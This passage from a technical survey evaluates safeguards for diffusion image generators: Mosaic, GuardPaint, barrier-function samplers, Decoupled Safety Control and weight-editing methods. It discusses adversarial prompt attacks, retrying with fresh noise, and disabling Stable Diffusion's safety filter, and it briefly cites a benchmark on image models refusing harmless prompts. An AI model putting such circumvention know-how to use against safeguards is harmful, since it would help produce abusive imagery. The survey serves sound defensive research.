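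Mosaic rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, then multiplies each value by that copy's share of the total disagreement at the patch. If the result is at least 0.07, the patch gets the copy's velocity. If no copy's result reaches 0.07, the patch keeps the base model's velocity. The table shows four patches from a picture of Mario and a polar bear, assuming the raw disagreement in each map runs from 0 to 5.

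| Patch | Disagreement (Mario, bear) | Result (Mario, bear) | Velocity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario's hat | 4.0, 0.2 | 0.76, 0.002 | Copy without Mario |
| Bear's back | 0.3, 5.0 | 0.003, 0.94 | Copy without bears |
| Sky | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.02, 0.02 | Base model |
| Where they touch | 2.0, 2.0 | 0.20, 0.20 | Both copies |

The last row shows a flaw in the published formula, which adds the velocities of all the copies that claim a patch. If two copies claim the same patch, it would move about twice as far as it should.

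The rescaling could also cause trouble in harmless pictures. When the unwanted concept is absent, the disagreement is small everywhere, but rescaling still stretches it to fill the range from 0 to 1. With a single unwanted concept, the copy's share is always 1, so the copy could take over most of the picture. Ko and colleagues' tests don't measure this because every prompt in their benchmark contains the concepts to be removed.

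The benchmark has about 28,000 prompts that combine two or three concepts from a list of ten cartoon characters and ten objects. A vision-language model judged whether the concepts were gone, with instructions to count ambiguous cases as gone. The table gives the percentage of successful removals. The comparison methods are EraseAnything and MACE, which Ko and colleagues had to adapt from an older type of network.

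| Concepts in the picture | MACE | EraseAnything | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two characters | 29.2 | 4.0 | 55.2 |
| Character and object | 20.9 | 2.9 | 34.2 |
| Two objects | 13.5 | 1.3 | 23.7 |
| Three characters | 22.9 | 2.6 | 24.8 |
| Two characters, one object | 21.9 | 1.0 | 23.5 |
| One character, two objects | 15.2 | 0.5 | 13.7 |
| Three objects | 8.4 | 0.0 | 7.7 |

Mosaic clearly does better with two concepts, but its lead almost disappears with three. EraseAnything was at a disadvantage because Ko and colleagues averaged its add-ons, so with two concepts each add-on had only half its usual weight.

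Some of Mosaic's failures come from the copies themselves. Used alone, they removed Luigi in every test but the wolf in only 16 percent of tests. If the two removals were independent, the copies' individual success rates would give a combined success rate of about 82 percent for pairs of characters and 33 percent for pairs of objects. Mosaic achieved 55 and 24 percent, so blending also lowers the success rate, especially for characters.

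Each unwanted concept requires an extra prediction at every blended step. With two concepts, blending throughout the run took 2.97 times the computation of the base model. Blending only during the first 21 of 28 steps took 2.55 times as much and lowered the success rate in a smaller test from 43.1 to 40.9 percent. Ending the blending after about 17 steps lowered the success rate to 35.5 percent. As with UVR, the later steps still mattered, although FLUX.1-dev takes most of its information from the text at the very start.

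Ko and colleagues did not test Mosaic on harmful content. Its maps might work for nudity and wounds, which occupy definite parts of a picture. They would be less suited to a humiliating scene, where the harm comes from the whole arrangement. Ko and colleagues point out the same difficulty with artistic styles, which cover the entire image. A success rate of 55 percent would also be low for a safeguard, especially since nobody wrote these prompts to defeat it.

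### GuardPaint: repairing the picture before it is finished

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman et al., 2026) uses an inpainter, a diffusion model that fills in a masked part of a picture, only when it detects unsafe content. The base model generates as usual, and late in the run a separate network, the auditor, checks the intermediate image for nudity and violence. If the auditor finds either, it marks the region and the inpainter proposes five replacements. The auditor scores them, and the sampler puts the best acceptable one back into the run.

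GuardPaint starts auditing after about 70 percent of the denoising steps, because earlier images are too noisy to judge. In the recommended setting, it audits only the last two steps. By then the unsafe content has fully formed, so GuardPaint paints over it instead of preventing it. If it repairs the image earlier, the base model still receives the harmful prompt, and flow-based models partly undo the repair, leaving blurred patches.

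The inpainter also needed careful training. An early version met its training objective by filling the masked region with plain blue. After Dhoot and colleagues penalised this, it smeared the region instead. It began to draw clothing only after they penalised large distortions more heavily.

They tested GuardPaint on several kinds of adversarial prompts. The table shows some of the attack success rates, in percent.

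| Model | Attack | No safeguard | GuardPaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DACA | 8.25 | 1.94 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SneakyPrompt | 7.00 | 1.79 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | MMA-Diffusion | 5.25 | 3.92 |
| FLUX.1-dev | SneakyPrompt | 8.25 | 6.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev | MMA-Diffusion | 4.25 | 2.44 |

The figures without a safeguard come from an existing benchmark, so differences in how the tests were run may explain part of the improvement. GuardPaint helped most on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model Dhoot and colleagues built the inpainter from. A harmless image needs only the auditor's check, but each audited step that triggers a repair adds 7 to 8 seconds on the two older models and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1-dev.

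GuardPaint accepts a repaired image only if its safety score is more than 0.01 higher than the unrepaired image's and it also meets minimum scores for visual quality and faithfulness to the prompt. If no repaired image qualifies, the run continues unchanged.

Dhoot and colleagues call this a non-regression guard, because a repair can't make the image worse by the auditor's scores. But if GuardPaint finds nudity and can't repair it acceptably, the user receives the unrepaired nude image.

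The faithfulness requirement makes this more likely for explicit prompts. Putting clothes on a figure departs from a prompt that asks for nudity, so a good repair can fail the requirement because it makes the image safe. Dhoot and colleagues recognise this risk and lower the faithfulness threshold from 0.55 to 0.45 towards the end of the run. The safety requirement is too lenient, because a repair only has to improve the safety score, not produce a safe image. A repair that raised the score from 0.10 to 0.12 could qualify.

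In a small test with ten adversarial prompts and five candidates per repair, GuardPaint accepted a replacement in 10 of 10 attempts on FLUX.1-dev, 10 of 12 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 10 of 16 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. GuardPaint may have made a successful repair at the next audited step after some of the six failures on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so they did not necessarily all end in an unsafe final image.

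An operator who puts safety first could withhold the image if the auditor still flags it at the last step. This rule would probably withhold few safe images, since the auditor correctly labelled 97 percent of those in its test set. It would not stop unsafe images that the auditor misses, and the auditor correctly labelled only 78 percent of the nude images and 89 percent of the violent ones.

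## Barrier functions: guarantees when safety can be written as a formula

GuardPaint can return an unsafe image when no repair passes its checks. Barrier functions can guarantee, under certain assumptions, that no finished sample breaks the safety rule. They come from control engineering, where they keep robots and vehicles away from obstacles. They work only if someone can write the rule as a formula.

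### The smallest safe correction

A barrier function h gives each sample x a number that is negative if x is unsafe and zero or positive if x is safe. The safe set contains every x with h(x) ≥ 0. For example, if a robot must stay to the left of a wall at position 1, h(x) = 1 − x.

At each step, the sampler enforces

h(next x) ≥ (1 − a) × h(current x)

where a is a setting between 0 and 1. In one step, h can lose at most a share a of its value, so a sample that starts inside the safe set can approach the boundary but never cross it.

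Suppose the model's next step would move the sample from x to x′. The program replaces h with its tangent at x, which makes the rule linear and gives the smallest sufficient correction an exact formula:

correction = s × ∇h / ‖∇h‖², where s = max(0, −a × h(x) − ∇h · (x′ − x))

Suppose the robot is at 0.2 and a is 0.5. Then h is 0.8 and may fall to 0.4, so the robot may move to position 0.6 at most. If the model's step leads to 0.5, s is 0 and nothing changes. If it leads to 0.9, s is 0.3 and the correction is −0.3.

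### SafeDiffuser and paths that get stuck

Some robots plan with a diffusion model that denoises a whole path at once, as a list of positions. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, added barrier functions to such a planner. For an oval obstacle centred at (x₀, y₀) with half-widths p and q, they used

h = ((x − x₀) / p)² + ((y − y₀) / q)² − 1

For a walking robot under a low roof, h is the roof's height minus the height of the robot's head. A stricter version also subtracts a multiple of the head's upward speed.

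Paths start as noise, so some positions begin inside obstacles, where h is negative. The rule shrinks this violation at every step but never fully removes it. The 2023 proof relied on the sampler's random noise to move a position the remaining distance into the safe set, so it guaranteed safety only with "almost probability 1". The published *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the target slightly inside the safe set. Suppose h starts at −2 and the steps reduce its distance from the target to 0.7 percent of the original. Moving the target from 0 to 0.02 changes the final h from −0.014 to 0.006, which is safe.

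The larger problem is that positions get stuck. Once a position is outside an obstacle, the rule stops it from passing through to the other side, even if the rest of the path ends up there. The path then has a sudden jump that no robot can follow, although every position in it satisfies the formula.

Xiao and colleagues proposed two variants to prevent this. One allows violations in the early steps, with a tolerance that shrinks to zero. The other starts with a limit loose enough that the initial noise satisfies it, then tightens the limit over the run. They also suggest running all the versions and keeping a path that has no stuck positions.

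The variants helped, but most paths still had jumps. In *SafeFlowMatcher*, Yang, Jang and Han (2025) reran SafeDiffuser 100 times in a maze and found jumps in 100 percent of the paths from the basic version, 72 percent with early tolerance and 69 percent with a moving limit. They counted any large jump, whereas SafeDiffuser counted only those at an obstacle's edge. They attribute the jumps to correcting noisy intermediate paths that the robot will never follow. Their own flow-based planner first generates a complete path without constraints, usually in a single step, and then corrects it. It produced no jumps in 100 trials.

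*Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2025) argues that SafeDiffuser would be too slow for some planners, because they try many candidate paths at every step and would have to solve its optimisation problem for each one. The paper's method instead simulates each movement and accepts it only if a backup controller could still bring the robot to safety afterwards. This requires an accurate model of how the robot moves and a working backup controller.

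### A safe region that narrows as the noise falls

*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) replaces h(x) with h(x) + ε. The allowance ε starts large enough for the initial noise to count as safe and shrinks to 0 by the last step. SafeDiffuser's moving limit has almost the same form. Both methods draw each step's random noise before computing the correction, so the correction can offset noise that would make the step unsafe. Gadginmath and colleagues prove safety for the separate steps that a real sampler takes, whereas SafeDiffuser's proofs treat denoising as continuous motion.

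In the next example, a sample starts at 3 and must end at or below 1. A flow-based model moves it toward 1.5 at each of four equal time steps. The allowance falls from 2 to 0, so the limit falls from 3 to 1.

| Step | Model's next position | Limit (1 + ε) | Corrected position | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.625 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 2.167 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.167 |
| 3 | 1.750 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.250 |
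| 4 | 1.500 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.500 |

Gadginmath and colleagues expect most of the correction to happen early, before the sample has fine detail that a correction could damage. In this example the corrections grow instead, because the model has no safe alternative to 1.5. A real model makes a new prediction from each corrected sample, so an early correction can lead it to a safe output that it would then finish without further correction. The method therefore distorts the output least when the model can already produce safe samples easily.

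### What the proof covers

The safety proof is a short induction. The sum h + ε is at least 0 at the start, and the rule keeps it from becoming negative. At the end ε is 0, so h is at least 0. The guarantee holds for every draw of the noise and for a safe set of any shape, including one in separate pieces.

The proof assumes that each correction satisfies the rule exactly, but the program satisfies only the tangent version. The two are the same for a wall, where h is a straight line. They differ for h(x) = 1 − x², which should keep x between −1 and 1. At x = 0.5 with a = 0.9, the tangent version allows a move to 1.175, outside the safe set. Smaller steps reduce the error, but Gadginmath and colleagues have no bound on how much of it accumulates. In their image test, the largest error in a single step was between 5.8 and 22.7, depending on how ε shrank, while the finished image had a tolerance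 of 0.005. Every finished sample in their experiments still met its constraint, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

A separate theorem is supposed to limit how far the corrections change the model's distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bound adds up the squared corrections, each divided by the variance of the noise at that step, so a correction made when the noise is heavy adds little to the total. But the proof wrongly assumes that the corrections don't depend on the noise just drawn.

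The bound can fail after a single step. Suppose the uncorrected result follows N(0, 1) and the upper limit is 0. The program moves every positive result to 0, so half of all samples land on a single value that has zero probability under the original model. The true divergence is therefore infinite, but the formula gives 0.25.

### Physics, bedrooms and a robot arm

The physics test used the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly shape and depend sensitively on the starting point. A diffusion model generated trajectories of 1,000 time steps, and the barrier required the average squared mismatch with the equations to stay below 0.001. The trajectory followed the true solution closely with the barrier, but departed from it without the barrier, even though it still formed a convincing butterfly shape. The barrier made nearly all of its corrections in the noisiest 40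 percent of the run.

Gadginmath and colleagues required a model trained on bedroom photographs to reproduce a given window, pixel for pixel, in a rectangle of 50 × 70 pixels. The model built a plausible room around it. In another test, the lower third of the picture had to be dark. With the barrier, the model drew dark furniture there, whereas an older method that forces the pixels into the allowed range at every step left a black band that looked like tape.

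They also switched the corrections off partway through. Switching them off for the last 5 percent of the run made no visible difference, but the fine lines in the window panes were lost at 30 percent and the view through the glass at 60 percent. With corrections only in the first tenth, a headboard appeared where the window should have been. Correcting only the early steps was not enough here, as with UVR and Mosaic.

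The robot test used a simulated arm that pushes a T-shaped block into place. The barrier limited how sharply the planned path could bend, since jerky movements can damage motors. The planner exceeded this limit an average of 14 times per episode without the barrier, and never in 100 episodes with it. None of these experiments involved an obstacle, so they don't show whether the narrowing region avoids the stuck paths that Yang and colleagues found.

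### AegisFlow: planning the whole run

The smallest correction at each step can be a poor choice for the run as a whole, because it lets the sample slide along the boundary. Liu, Zhang and You (2026), in *AegisFlow*, choose all the corrections together by trying to minimise one total cost:

the sum over the run of (λ/2 × ‖correction‖² + β × B) + a final cost

The final cost measures how far the output is from what the user wants, and B grows without limit as the sample nears the boundary. If B rises steeply enough, a run that touched the boundary would have an infinite cost, so the best run stays inside the boundary, usually some distance from it.

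Nobody can compute that best run exactly for a large model, so AegisFlow approximates it by repeating the whole generation, up to 15 times in the maze and image tests, and adjusting the corrections after each attempt. AegisFlow gets better results this way but loses part of the formal guarantee. Liu and colleagues state that their safety proof does not cover the approximation, and they suggest adding a step-by-step correction as a backstop.

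In the maze, AegisFlow kept further from the obstacles than SafeFlowMatcher. The smallest values of the two obstacle formulas along its path were 0.049 and 0.071, compared with 0.020 and 0.041 for SafeFlowMatcher. Its paths were also smoother, but planning took 44 seconds, compared with 4.2 for SafeFlowMatcher and 4.8 for SafeDiffuser. In a test with a robot arm, 98 percent of AegisFlow's runs reached the goal without breaking a constraint, up from 22 percent for an unconstrained flow-based planner. The missing guarantee still matters in practice, because the other 2 percent did not.

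### Distortion and computing time

The table compares constrained with unconstrained sampling. Higher is better for all the quality measures.

| Task and method | Quality, without → with constraint | Time, without → with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, basic SafeDiffuser (2023 test) | Score 1.02 → 0.77 | 7 → 106 ms per step |
| Walking robot, basic SafeDiffuser | Score 0.35 → 0.31 | 37 → 183 ms per step |
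| Robot arm, basic SafeDiffuser | Reward 0.65 → 0.93 | 38 → 88 ms per step |
| Maze, SafeDiffuser with moving limit (rerun) | Score 1.57 → 1.51 | 3.7 → 4.8 ms per step |
| Maze, SafeFlowMatcher | Score 1.63 → 1.63 | 3.5 → 4.7 ms per step |
| Block pushing, narrowing region | Reward 0.92 → 0.92 | 47 → 63 ms per plan |
| Bedrooms, narrowing region | Diversity 7.35 → about 6.6 | About 13 percent more |

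The large slowdowns in the 2023 tests came from a general-purpose solver. Yang and colleagues used the exact formula for the correction, which takes about one millisecond. The robot arm's reward rose under the constraint, perhaps because respecting the joint limits prevented collisions.

For the bedrooms, the diversity score covers only the area outside the window. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute the drop in this score to the window, which narrows the range of rooms that fit around it. They also report an FID of about 47 between 500 constrained and 500 unconstrained images. This is hard to interpret because small samples inflate FID, and they don't report the FID between two unconstrained sets.

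### Why a harmful image has no barrier

A wall's position can be written as a formula, but nobody has a formula for a harmful image, so the obvious substitute is a trained classifier. An operator could set h(x) to 0.5 minus a detector's nudity score, and the proof would then guarantee that no finished image scores above 0.5. An attack success rate measured with the same detector would be zero even if some of the images showed nudity.

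Gadginmath and colleagues tried classifiers and CLIP scores as barriers, and several of these attempts failed. Some unsafe images received confident "safe" ratings, so the program detected no violation and made no correction. A barrier built on GuardPaint's auditor would likewise treat the 22 percent of nude images that the auditor misses as safe.

Using the smallest correction could make this worse, because the smallest edit that changes a classifier's output is an adversarial attack. The barrier could alter a few textures and leave the nudity in place.

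AegisFlow's image experiment also relies on a learned model to define its constraint. The task was to edit photographs of faces, for instance to make a person look older, without changing who the person appears to be. The constraint limited the distance between the original and edited faces, as measured by the face-recognition network ArcFace. The average similarity was 0.90 with AegisFlow and 0.73 with a similar editing method that had no constraint. But even if AegisFlow's guarantee were exact, it would cover only the distance measured by ArcFace, and a human might still not recognise the person.

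Some rules for images can be written as formulas. One example is a minimum distance from a stored photograph, which is the idea behind repulsion from examples, but this rule excludes only near-copies. Guarantees based on agreement between models don't require a definition of harm, but they depend on how much the models overlap.

Even an exact formula for pixels may fail on Stable Diffusion, because the model denoises a compressed code. Gadginmath and colleagues applied the window constraint to the decoded picture at every step, and the window came out blurred and in the wrong colours. They attribute this to the decoder having no exact inverse, but their barrier already measured the decoded picture, so enforcing it exactly would have produced the right window. More likely, the decoder was too complicated for the tangent to approximate well, or no compressed code decodes to precisely that window.

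## How well the safeguards work and what they cost

Nobody has a formula for what makes an image harmful, so researchers have to judge image safeguards by testing them, and most papers run the same few tests. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) tests SLD, SAFREE, Safety-Guided Flow and two weight-editing methods on the same prompts. It also introduces DSC, an add-on for SLD and SAFREE that had the lowest attack success rates in the comparison.

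### How Decoupled Safety Control works

SLD and SAFREE use one description of the harm to define what to avoid, judge whether the image seems harmful, and decide which way to push it and for how long. The paper argues that this works badly when harmful and harmless content overlap, as in a prompt for an underwear advertisement. DSC makes these decisions separately at every denoising step.

Each step begins with the usual SLD or SAFREE correction. DSC then computes two signals from the noise predictions. For SLD they are

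harm signal = prompt − harm

content signal = prompt − blank

For SAFREE, the harm signal is the prediction for the original prompt minus the prediction for the edited prompt, and the content signal is the prediction for the edited prompt minus the prediction for a blank prompt. SLD and SAFREE already compute all the predictions DSC uses, so DSC needs no extra passes through the network.

DSC then chooses among a direct extra correction, a milder one that spares the prompt's content, and no correction. It rejects a correction that overlaps too much with the content it should preserve (a cosine similarity above 0.56). It also rejects one if the preserved content no longer matches the prompt well, or if the correction would affect too small a part of the image or prompt. It then uses the remaining correction that is closest to the harm signal.

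The milder correction leaves out most of the overlap with the content to preserve. If a correction has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with that content, the overlapping part has length 0.5. DSC removes 0.5 / 0.56 = 89 percent of this part, leaving about 0.05. The part at right angles to the content keeps its length of 0.87. After 72 percent of the steps, DSC starts to fade its corrections to 15 percent of their strength.

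If the overlap is above 0.56 for both corrections, DSC adds nothing, so in the most entangled cases the only protection comes from SLD or SAFREE.

The paper also replaced each of DSC's five stages in turn with SAFREE's behaviour. On the largest prompt set, the attack success rate was 60.1 percent for SAFREE alone, 16.7 percent with the full method, and between 39.4 and 49.2 percent with one stage replaced. Replacing any single stage removed more than half of the improvement. The paper came out without code, so anyone checking these results has to reimplement the method first.

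### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The two weight-editing methods are ESD, which fine-tunes the model to steer away from a concept, and RECE, which edits the layers that connect the prompt to the image. The table gives attack success rates for nudity in percent, using NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6 to detect it. FID and CLIP scores come from 10,000 harmless captions.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
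|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| ESD | 45.6 | 42.2 | 62.8 | 27.4 | 30.6 |
| RECE | 17.7 | 28.4 | 65.1 | 33.9 | 30.3 |
| SLD | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| SLD with Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8 | 35.3 | 29.7 | 36.8 | 28.1 |
| SLD with DSC | 8.9 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 32.7 | 28.7 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1 | 16.4 | 42.3 | 23.7 | 30.4 |
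| SAFREE with DSC | 2.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 21.0 | 30.4 |

On the 1,000 prompts in MMA-Diffusion, the 95 percent confidence interval for DSC's advantage over Safety-Guided Flow is 22 to 29 percentage points when both are paired with SAFREE. Five PhD students also rated the images without knowing which method had produced them, and judged 13.1 percent unsafe with DSC and 47.9 percent with Safety-Guided Flow.

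The other two sets are small, with 79 and 116 prompts. The same two combinations differ by two images on Ring-A-Bell and about three on UnlearnDiff, which is too few to rank them.

The table omits an obvious alternative, the plain negative prompt. Choi and colleagues compared it with SAFREE, using the same eight chatbot-generated keywords for both. Attacks succeeded less often against the negative prompt than against SAFREE on P4D (33.1 against 38.4 percent), UnlearnAtk (17.6 against 19.0 percent) and MMA-Diffusion (42.3 against 59.6 percent), but the negative prompt's CLIP score was slightly lower (30.4 against 30.8).

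The table also leaves out stronger weight-editing methods. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares SLD with several methods that change the model's weights. Averaged over five prompt sets, attacks succeeded 67.6 percent of the time without a safeguard, 59.8 percent with SLD, and 2.5 percent with STEREO, an erasure method. The rate was 1.0 percent with DES and 0.4 percent with AdvUnlearn, which both retrain the text encoder. It was 1.2 percent with SAGE, the paper's own method, which builds on DES.

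On MMA-Diffusion, none of these four methods let through more than 2.2 percent of attacks, while DSC and Choi and colleagues' CRG, on the same base model and sampler, each let through around 16 percent at best. An operator who only needs to block nudity and can retrain the text encoder will probably get better protection from retraining it than from steering the sampler.

### One method, several scores

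The table below compares attack success rates on MMA-Diffusion from three papers, all measured using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and NudeNet. Each column is named after the method its paper introduced.

| Method | DSC paper | CRG paper | SAGE paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 96.2 | 94.9 | 80.4 |
| SLD | 88.1 | 88.5 | 74.3 |
| SAFREE | 60.1 | 61.1 | – |
| ESD | 62.8 | 24.2 | – |
| RECE | 65.1 | 69.5 | 36.1 |

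The first two columns agree closely on SLD and SAFREE but not on ESD, which looks mediocre in one paper and good in the other. *When Safety Collides* used ESD to erase SLD's whole list of harms at once and found almost no effect. On I2P, 42.0 percent of images were harmful, compared with 42.2 percent for the unprotected model. A new method's apparent advantage therefore depends partly on how its developers set up the older methods.

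The results also depend on the sampler. When Choi and colleagues switched from a random sampler to a deterministic one, the success rate on MMA-Diffusion rose from 45.3 to 59.8 percent for the negative prompt and fell from 16.4 to 9.9 percent for CRG.

DSC and CRG score almost the same on MMA-Diffusion, but neither paper tested the other's method. DSC's score is probably fairer, because its settings came from separate calibration data, while CRG's developers chose its keywords partly by looking at MMA-Diffusion images.

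### What a low rate shows

The DSC comparison tested every method on the same published prompts, none of which had been optimised against DSC. Other researchers had collected them earlier because they worked on unprotected models or got past older safeguards. A low rate therefore shows that someone who copies known prompts will usually fail, but it gives little evidence about whether someone who knows the safeguard could find a prompt that defeats it. The DSC paper acknowledges that people may find ways around such mechanisms.

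*SafeGuider* (2025) tested a different kind of safeguard, which works with the encoded prompt, against attackers who had full knowledge of the model and the safeguard. These attackers succeeded at most 1.84 percent of the time, compared with 0.46 percent for reused attack prompts. The result is encouraging, but the safeguard's own developers designed the attacks, and a stronger attack might do better.

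An attacker can also retry a prompt with new starting noise, whereas the DSC test generated one image per prompt. If every prompt had a 16.7 percent chance of success on each try, 84 percent of prompts would succeed at least once in ten tries. The true figure is lower, because some prompts nearly always fail and others nearly always work, but it could still be well above 16.7 percent.

### Newer models

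Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022. Choi and colleagues repeated their nudity test on Stable Diffusion XL and on Stable Diffusion 3, which is flow-based. The table shows attack success rates on MMA-Diffusion.

| Method | SD 1.4 | SD XL | SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 94.9 | 44.0 | 48.6 |
| SAFREE | 61.1 | 17.9 | 13.1 |
| Negative prompt | 45.3 | 6.4 | 9.0 |
| DNG | 13.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
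| CRG | 16.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The safeguards also work on the newer models, and on this set they even seem to work better there. But the prompts themselves were only about half as effective on those models, probably because their makers had tuned them to older ones. On P4D, CRG did worse on both newer models, at 6.0 percent compared with 2.6 percent on the old one.

DSC also worked on Stable Diffusion 3. Paired with SAFREE, it lowered the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 27.8 to 3.8 percent, or from 22 images to 3. The paper includes no Stable Diffusion 3 tests with SLD or on the larger prompt set.

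Flux has had less testing. *DiSCO* (2026), a defence that optimises prompts, covers Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 but also reuses published prompts in its main tests. Yang and colleagues tested their safeguard, UVR, on Flux, where it suppressed nudity much better than weapons. So a low rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is reasonable evidence that a method can work on a flow-based model, but the operator would have to retune the method and measure the rate again with prompts written for the new model.

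### Harms other than nudity

Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, using mostly adversarial prompts. The share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year. The rate for nudity, the category most safeguard papers concentrate on, stayed flat, while the rates for hate and self-harm rose most steeply. The researchers suggest that developers filter sexual content and largely leave other categories alone, and that more realistic images also raise the measured rates.

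Results for other harms are weaker. On the CoPro prompts, which cover seven kinds of harm, adding DSC to SAFREE lowered the average probability of an inappropriate image from 15.3 to 8.8 percent, as judged by Q16. Two other automatic judges found similar improvements, but human raters found a much smaller one, from 13.0 to 10.7 percent. When DSC was added to SLD, humans and classifiers agreed more closely, and the rate judged by humans fell from 18.3 to 11.9 percent.

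A method can also remain effective on a new model for one type of harm but become less effective for another. In *When Safety Collides*, SLD with a list of violent terms reduced the number of harmful images from violent prompts by 88 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but by only 54 percent on Stable Diffusion 3. With sexual prompts and a list of sexual terms, the reduction on Stable Diffusion 3 was still 85 percent.

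### Computing time

A negative prompt adds nothing to the two predictions that ordinary guidance makes at each step. SLD, DNG and CRG each add a third, which means about half as much computation again. Choi and colleagues measured the seconds per image on one graphics card:

| Model | No safeguard | SAFREE | CRG | TraSCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 3.20 | 4.67 | 4.80 | 11.59 |
| SD XL | 6.01 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 25.12 |
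| SD 3 | 5.52 | 7.32 | 7.47 | 23.23 |

TraSCE, an older method, computes gradients during sampling, so it takes about four times as long as sampling without a safeguard. It still let through more attacks than CRG in most of the tests. DSC adds much less time, 0.16 seconds on top of SAFREE's 4.94, though it was timed on a faster card.

Covering more harms can slow image generation more than switching to a more sophisticated method. CASG, the version of SLD that keeps its categories separate, takes about one more second per image for each additional category. The relative slowdown would also be greater on distilled models that make only one prediction per step, because a method that needs three predictions would triple the computation.

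Changing the weights requires extra training but doesn't slow sampling. The training can be modest. Yousaf and colleagues, for example, retrained only the text encoder, with two passes over 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts.

### What FID hides

SAFREE with DSC has a better FID (21.0) than the unprotected model (25.0), but this doesn't show that the safeguard improves the pictures. DSC lowered the CLIP score with both SLD and SAFREE, so the images fit their captions slightly less well. FID also depends on the number of images, and the same combination scored 17.1 on 30,000 captions.

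FID compares averages over thousands of images, so damage to a small group of them can leave the score almost unchanged or even improve it. Suppose some image feature averages 0 in real photographs and 0.5 in the unprotected model's images. A safeguard ruins the 1 percent of images that show beaches, lowering the feature by 3 in each. The overall average drops from 0.50 to 0.47, and its squared difference from the real average, which is one part of the FID, improves from 0.25 to 0.22.

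Yousaf and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They used TIFA, which checks details such as the colours and numbers of objects, to measure how well images matched their prompts.

| Method | FID | TIFA, all prompts | TIFA, food |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 17.2 | 76.3 | 84.1 |
| SLD | 21.9 | 73.9 | 82.3 |
| DES | 16.2 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.7 | 63.1 | 68.7 |
| SAGE | 15.9 | 75.4 | 83.5 |

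DES has a better FID score than the original model and a much better one than SLD, but SLD follows prompts more faithfully. Yousaf and colleagues attribute DES's weaker prompt-following to its retrained text encoder, which makes the encodings of different prompts more similar. For food prompts, the spread of the encodings under DES fell to 68 percent of the original.

SLD leaves the encoder unchanged and avoids that problem, but in a separate test that asked for two objects in one picture, its success rate fell from 34.9 to 25.8 percent. AdvUnlearn, which blocked the most attacks, scored only 20.5 percent.

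FID also combines lost diversity with every other kind of change in a single score, and none of these comparisons measures diversity separately. Kirchhof and colleagues measured it separately for SPELL and found that it clearly fell.

### Damage close to the forbidden concept

Papers usually compute FID and CLIP scores on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that most of these captions have little to do with the erased concept, so the images generated from them would hardly be affected. To find out whether blocking nudity also degrades images of swimwear, statues or breastfeeding, researchers have to test those subjects directly.

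Choi and colleagues blocked Van Gogh's style and checked whether GPT-4o and 30 human participants could still recognise four other painters' styles. The table gives the percentage of images that each judge assigned to the right painter.

| Method | Van Gogh, GPT-4o | Van Gogh, people | Others, GPT-4o | Others, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 80 | 84 | 90 | 80 |
| SAFREE | 40 | 42 | 74 | 81 |
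| Negative prompt | 40 | 38 | 74 | 82 |
| DNG | 15 | 30 | 70 | 72 |
| CRG | 10 | 26 | 78 | 82 |

According to GPT-4o, every method damaged the other painters' styles, but the human participants noticed this only with DNG. In a similar test with actors, using CRG to block Brad Pitt on Stable Diffusion XL reduced recognition of four other actors from 93 to 76 percent according to one automatic judge, but only from 100 to 96 percent according to another. Some damage to neighbouring concepts seems likely, but estimates of its size depend heavily on the judge.

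*OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound risky, found that five leading image models commonly refused them. Sampling-time steering rarely leads to a refusal. It changes the picture instead, often without any notice to the user, so a benchmark that counts refusals would miss the change.

The nudity benchmarks can reward a safeguard for removing nudity that some sites, such as one for art students, might want to allow. One of the UnlearnDiff prompts asks for a painting of a female body by Artemisia Gentileschi, a Baroque artist who painted many nudes. The test counts a nude as a successful attack, and it counts a dress added by the safeguard as a success for the safeguard.

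## Removing the safeguard from an open-weight model

Anyone who downloads a model's weights controls the sampling loop and can remove any safeguard in it. This became clear soon after the release of the first widely used open-weight image model.

### Stable Diffusion's safety filter

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, along with a safety filter, a separate classifier built on CLIP. The filter compared each finished picture with a stored list of sexual concepts and replaced any picture that came too close to one of them with a black image. It classifies pictures well enough that Friedrich and colleagues used it as one of their four evaluators.

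The safeguard was much weaker as a barrier. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that carefully worded prompts could get past it and that anyone who had downloaded the model could switch it off in the code. The model's licence also restricted its use, but Stability AI had no practical way to enforce those restrictions on other people's computers.

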